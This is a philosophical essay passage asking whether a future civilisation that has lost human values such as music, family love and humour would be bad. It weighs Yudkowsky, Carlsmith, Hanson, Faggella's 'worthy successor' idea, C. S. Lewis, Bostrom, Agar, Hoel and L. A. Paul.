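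The evidence that people underestimate how much their values will change is therefore suggestive but not strong. It may also not apply to predictions about other beings. The social psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people don't hold this belief about others. We might be more realistic about how far our distant descendants' values will differ from ours than about how our own would change after an upgrade. Suppose a woman agrees to become an upload because she is sure she will still love the piano in 300 years. She is predicting her own tastes over a period thirty times as long as any in these studies, and her uploaded mind could change much faster than theirs did.

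## Would it be bad if human values were lost?

In a hypothetical future a thousand years from now, a civilisation descended from ours fills the solar system. Its members are happy, treat one another justly and love finding things out. Music means no more to them than the hum of a fan does to us. They bring up their young well, but no mother feels more for her own child than for anybody else's. They can explain why a joke is funny, but none has ever laughed at one. The last humans who cared about these things died peacefully of old age.

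It matters that the deaths are peaceful, because killing people would be wrong whatever their successors valued. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with the same number of new, very similar humans. Every human value would survive, but he thinks we should strongly resist the exchange because people are not disposable. Our imagined civilisation raises the different question of whether the outcome is bad even though nobody has wronged anyone.

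### One missing value

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines three minds that each have nearly all our values but lack one:

- The first has no wish for novelty. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.
- The second doesn't mind whether its feelings are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.
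- The third doesn't value experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

Many people reply that this view is provincial, and that a galaxy of beings quite unlike us could find their own lives worthwhile. Yudkowsky hopes for such beings, including ones whose pleasures he couldn't share, but he thinks they will exist only if somebody who wants them brings them about. A mind that maximises paperclips wouldn't want them. The wish for a future full of surprising minds is itself a human value, and only some humans have it. People who say we should let the future go its own way usually picture interesting aliens, not a universe of paperclips.

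Our imagined civilisation passes all three tests, since its members have experiences, enjoy them and keep discovering new things about the real world. Yudkowsky might still object that "happy, just and curious" are short words with complicated meanings. For example, we would want to know what makes these beings happy, and what justice means among people who love nobody in particular. But if they are happy, just and curious in the ways we mean, they have already inherited a lot from us.

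### Do values add up or multiply?

How much we would lose by leaving out one value depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has 100 units of resources to divide among ten things that humans value, and each thing yields value equal to the square root of its share. An even split gives the best possible total, about 31.6. If the designers forget one of the ten and split everything evenly among the other nine, the total is 30, or 95% of the best. If they forget three, such as music, family and humour, the total is still 84% of the best. But if we multiply the ten values together instead of adding them, forgetting even one reduces the result to zero.

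Some values seem to multiply the worth of others. Without consciousness, friendship and discovery might be worth nothing. Music seems more like a value that adds to the total, because many people who don't care for it have excellent lives. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore not typical of small differences in values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

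The sum assumes, however, that the designers get everything else right. Carlsmith says that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a planner wants a city to have a rich musical life and counts concerts. Among real cities, more concerts probably mean more enjoyment. But an extremely powerful planner that maximised the count might hold trillions of one-second concerts in empty rooms. This would be so unlike an ordinary city that a high count would no longer be evidence of enjoyment. Carlsmith points out that the argument needs a much fuller explanation of when and why a measure stops being reliable.

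### Are other humans a threat too?

The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to humans as well as AI. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or a happy life inside a machine that simulates experiences. Yudkowsky treats both as disasters. If these friends still held their views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip makers by his standards.

We saw that two people can support the same hospital today but want opposite futures once technology makes those futures possible. Carlsmith borrows a similar example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians who took their principles to extremes might fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious believers might have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones, and defenders of strict moral rules might make us all libertarians.

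The same suspicion can extend to my own future self. If value is so fragile that only a perfect copy of my values will do, I can't trust anyone else with the future, or even myself after I read a moving book or fall in love, since my values may have shifted slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith uses it to show how demanding the standard is. He thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he is wary of judging people by what they would do if they turned their values into a single formula and rearranged every galaxy to suit it.

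We have seen how uncertain it is that humans will converge after reflection, so a defender of fragility may do better to answer that we should prevent any one mind from controlling everything. A woman with no ear for music, no wish for a family and no sense of humour could be a good neighbour, and even a good prime minister. She would worry us only if she were designing every mind that would ever live. Similarly, the civilisation we imagined is much less troubling if it exists alongside others that still make music.

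### Hanson on strange descendants

Hanson thinks people who fear AI because its values might differ from ours overlook how much human values change anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds advanced AI. They might also be alive at the same time as us and have much more power than us.

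In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributes the tendency to treat AIs as alien "others" partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. He prefers to see them as family. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he describes AIs as literally our descendants, using "genes" to mean anything that codes for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, including culture. We are now giving AIs tendencies to value laughter, love, friendship, art, music, law and inquiry, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they help to build.

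Hanson expects AIs to inherit laughter, love and music, among other things, but our imagined civilisation has lost all three. He could still call its members our descendants because they kept law and inquiry, so descendants in his sense could lack much of what we value. He also argues that hostility to strange descendants is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection generally produces instincts that make us favour our descendants. That might explain an instinct without giving us a reason to follow it. A couple who decide not to have children also fail by the standard of natural selection, but most of us don't think they have made a mistake.

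Carlsmith agrees that fear of difference has a terrible history, but says some differences deserve fear. If Bob differs from his neighbours in wanting to murder babies, they are right to keep him away from their babies. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AIs will fit into a human economy to claiming that they will have human-like values.

A further problem with Hanson's appeal to history is that almost any being is glad that nobody gave it different values. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, but if we carelessly created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't made them more like us. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad of how values have changed. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong, and would then be glad that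 later generations abolished it. But Hanson denies that reason has done much to change values. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and we want the future to be good by our own standards, their example gives us a reason to *steer* our descendants' values.

Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about steering them, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the discomfort. We might feel the same discomfort if we could secretly guarantee that the people of our imagined civilisation would love music, whatever they might otherwise have become.

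### Should we want a worthy successor?

Some people go further than Hanson and hope that AI will replace us. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, uses the term *worthy successor* for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. He suggested that if AI could carry it much further and have forms of experience we can't imagine, we should let it.

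Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article, reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. The guests didn't necessarily agree with the views discussed there. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, used the event to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Some guests hoped to merge with AI or to enhance humanity. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. Samuel thinks that these views are becoming highly influential, but that most people would find them repugnant. We can't tell from one invitation-only event how many people in the industry hold them.

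In a conversation recorded in January for NonZero Newsletter (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether it matters if an AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid, so Faggella doesn't welcome just any replacement. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he has asked many guests, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, what would make a successor worthy. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable and says that we should not resist it, even though the machines may displace us from existence. But inevitability alone is not a reason to stop resisting, since we try to delay death even though it is inevitable.

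"Succession" can mean that AIs make the important decisions while humans continue to live good lives, or that AIs are the only beings left. Someone could accept the first without the second. For example, they might want incorruptible machines to run the courts but not want AIs to replace humans.

Samuel objects to the second that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reason for us not to volunteer for extinction, but it is a weaker objection to our imagined civilisation, whose members are also valuable to themselves and whose arrival killed nobody. Faggella's argument has a different problem, which is that no reliable test for consciousness exists. If what matters is that consciousness continues, we would need to know that our successor was conscious before letting it replace us.

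Critics of succession also compare it to replacing a forest with plastic trees that are greener and more varied. For any list of a forest's good qualities, a machine could increase everything on the list and still leave us with something we didn't want. Supporters reply that plastic trees are a poor example of a replacement. A better forest might have living trees as tall as redwoods, peaches on the branches and no mosquitoes. But even people who would love to walk in it might not want it to replace every forest on Earth. Similarly, we could be glad that our imagined civilisation existed and still be sorry that it was the only one.

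### Staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends our attachment to human life without claiming that it is best for everyone. He accepts enhancement up to roughly what humans can already achieve, but rejects anything far beyond it. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar holds *species relativism*, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. On this view, our imagined civilisation isn't mistaken about music, and we wouldn't be mistaken to refuse to become like it.

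Russell Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this argument. People everywhere tend to love their kin and want security, but they disagree about much else. Many humans also resent their limits and would like to live longer or understand more, so enhancement might serve human values. Agar accepts that people want these things but worries that getting them would mean losing other things we value, such as our attachments to the people we love now.

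The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes a stronger position in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, arguing that being human has moral worth in itself, separate from happiness. He is moved by the plaster casts of mothers sheltering their children at Pompeii because he recognises the people in them. He proposes a *Shakespeare test* for any future civilisation, which it passes if its life still reflects something in Shakespeare's plays and its members can still appreciate them.

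Greater powers alone need not lead to failure, since, as Hoel points out, several characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. But our imagined civilisation would do badly. It might follow the politics of *Julius Caesar*, but it would see little point in a comedy, and it would find it strange that the king in *King Lear* cares more about his three daughters than about other women.

Hoel supports his view with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose drugged citizens are happy but have lost human relationships. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), however, argues that these citizens are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, so they are less intelligent and less free than we are. Bostrom also argues that posthumans could have dignity in both its main senses, as a right to basic respect and as personal excellence. Our imagined civilisation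 is a harder case than Huxley's, because its people are free and capable as well as happy.

Hoel also says that we can't make moral judgements about societies too different from ours. If so, it is hard to see how he can call them horrors. He could answer that he is horrified by the break with us, not by how those societies would seem from inside. One of his readers thinks that a break would be welcome, since human nature makes us favour our families, ignore distant dangers and destroy other species. Hoel prefers a human future even though he accepts that it might include more religious wars and even another holocaust. Anyone who agrees with him has to explain why laughter and family love are worth that risk when the alternative is a more just civilisation.

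### The dead hand of the planners

If we decided that music, family and humour must last, we could try to build them into every future mind. C. S. Lewis warned against this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), and Carlsmith quotes and examines his argument at length. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to shape human nature completely. That generation, or a few hundred people within it whom he called the *conditioners*, would decide what everyone after them valued. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those generations would use them.

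Parents and teachers have always influenced children. Lewis thought the good ones passed on a moral law that they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would recognise no such law, and would shape people as a poultry-keeper shapes chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with affecting which person comes to exist. If Alice loves paperclips, and I break into her house and alter her brain so that she loves joy instead, I have wronged her. But if I create Bob rather than Alice because he will love joy, I haven't overruled anybody. Bob has no earlier values for me to suppress, and he is as free to act on his values as I am on mine.

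This distinction is less helpful with children, as Carlsmith admits. A young child already exists but has no settled values, so her parents can't simply ask what she would endorse. If they teach her to share, they are partly creating the person who will later approve of sharing. Lewis would say that only an objective moral law can make this legitimate. Carlsmith replies that if no such law exists, believing in one won't make anybody less of a tyrant, and that we need a narrower idea of tyranny.

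Bostrom answers a similar worry from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that technology would place the living in bondage to the dead. Bostrom points out that our descendants would probably have better technology than ours, so they could remove any capacities we gave them that they disliked. This is a good answer for strength or intelligence, which people can have without wanting, but a weaker one for values. Someone whose parents had made her love music would judge their choice by values that included that love, and with lock-in she might never be able to change those values.

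If we steered future values too firmly, we would become Lewis's conditioners. But the ancestors of our imagined civilisation could also be conditioners, if a few of them removed music, family love and humour from everyone else. Lewis's warning is about how a civilisation gets its values, so we can't use it to judge whether a world without laughter is worse.

### Values that might already be ours

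Bostrom relies on the dispositional theory of David Lewis (no relation to C. S. Lewis), on which your values are whatever you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thought clearly. Lewis specifies "want to want" because people sometimes have desires they would rather not have, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. He requires perfect acquaintance because we can misjudge what we have never experienced.

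On this theory, some posthuman values may already be ours, so Bostrom can defend them without asking us to abandon human ones. Helping people reach those values would be a way of favouring human beings. He adds that this matters even if we don't survive as the same people, because we can value things besides ourselves.

In our example, the theory lets us judge what the civilisation has gained separately from what it has lost. Suppose its members take a joy in discovery far deeper than anything a human brain can feel. That joy may be a value for us even though we can't imagine it, but it doesn't follow that their indifference to music is one too. We would have to ask whether, if we knew both lives perfectly, we would want to want the one without music. Perhaps we would if the new joy needed the part of the mind that music now occupies. If the two could exist together, it is hard to see why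 we would want to lose either.

Nobody today fully knows what a posthuman life is like, so we might consult people who later experience both conditions. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers. Bostrom makes a similar argument for greater capacities. Someone who has always been deaf is poorly placed to judge the value of hearing music, and humans may be just as poorly placed to judge the value of whatever posthumans can do.

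Appealing to judges who have experienced both conditions works best when a change only adds something. A person who gains hearing as an adult still knows what silence was like. The imagined civilisation, however, has lost capacities, and a judge who can no longer be moved by music may be no better able to assess that loss than someone who never had the ability.

### Whose verdict counts?

The philosopher L. A. Paul has described a problem that affects both the theory and the judges. As Blackford explains, Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches you something you can learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which you evaluate it. She asks which set of preferences should then concern you most: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

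Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that life as a vampire is wonderful. They seem like ideal judges because they have been both human and vampire. But if becoming vampires changed what they care about, their approval proves little, just as the listener's approval proved little after a company altered him to adore its jingles.

Someone deciding whether to join our imagined civilisation would meet the same difficulty with every witness:

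| Who judges | What they know of music, family love and humour | What they know of the new life | What they would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human today | They feel their appeal | Only descriptions | Joining would be a terrible loss |
| Someone born into the civilisation | Only descriptions | They live it | There is nothing to miss |
| A human who joined long ago | They remember caring | They live it | They are glad they joined |
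| Someone who can switch between the two | They feel their appeal half the time | They live it half the time | It may depend on the day |

The last judge looks best, because she never permanently loses her acquaintance with either life. If she preferred the new life even on the days when she could laugh, her verdict would deserve a lot of weight. If she always preferred whichever life she was living, more experience wouldn't settle the question. The dispositional theory would then give no clear answer, because it has no rule for which of her two states counts as thinking clearly.

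Blackford argues that we have no choice but to decide by our present values. This is less conservative than it sounds, because those values include some openness to change. People become parents, soldiers and doctors knowing that they will end up caring about different things. But a medical student can watch doctors at work and ask them how the job has changed them. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so the first volunteers would have no one to watch or ask. Blackford compares their choice to setting off on an adventure rather than training for a profession, and recommends small steps with pauses to take stock.

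Changing in small steps would help only if someone remained who could notice what was lost. A civilisation as just as the one we have imagined would presumably let people in a few towns keep music, family life and humour if they wanted to. Its other citizens could visit, or spend a year there with their old capacities restored. If they all came home unimpressed, that would be some evidence that they had outgrown these things, but if many refused to leave, it would suggest that the others were missing something. Nobody could run this test once the last town had emptied, even though everyone would then be content.
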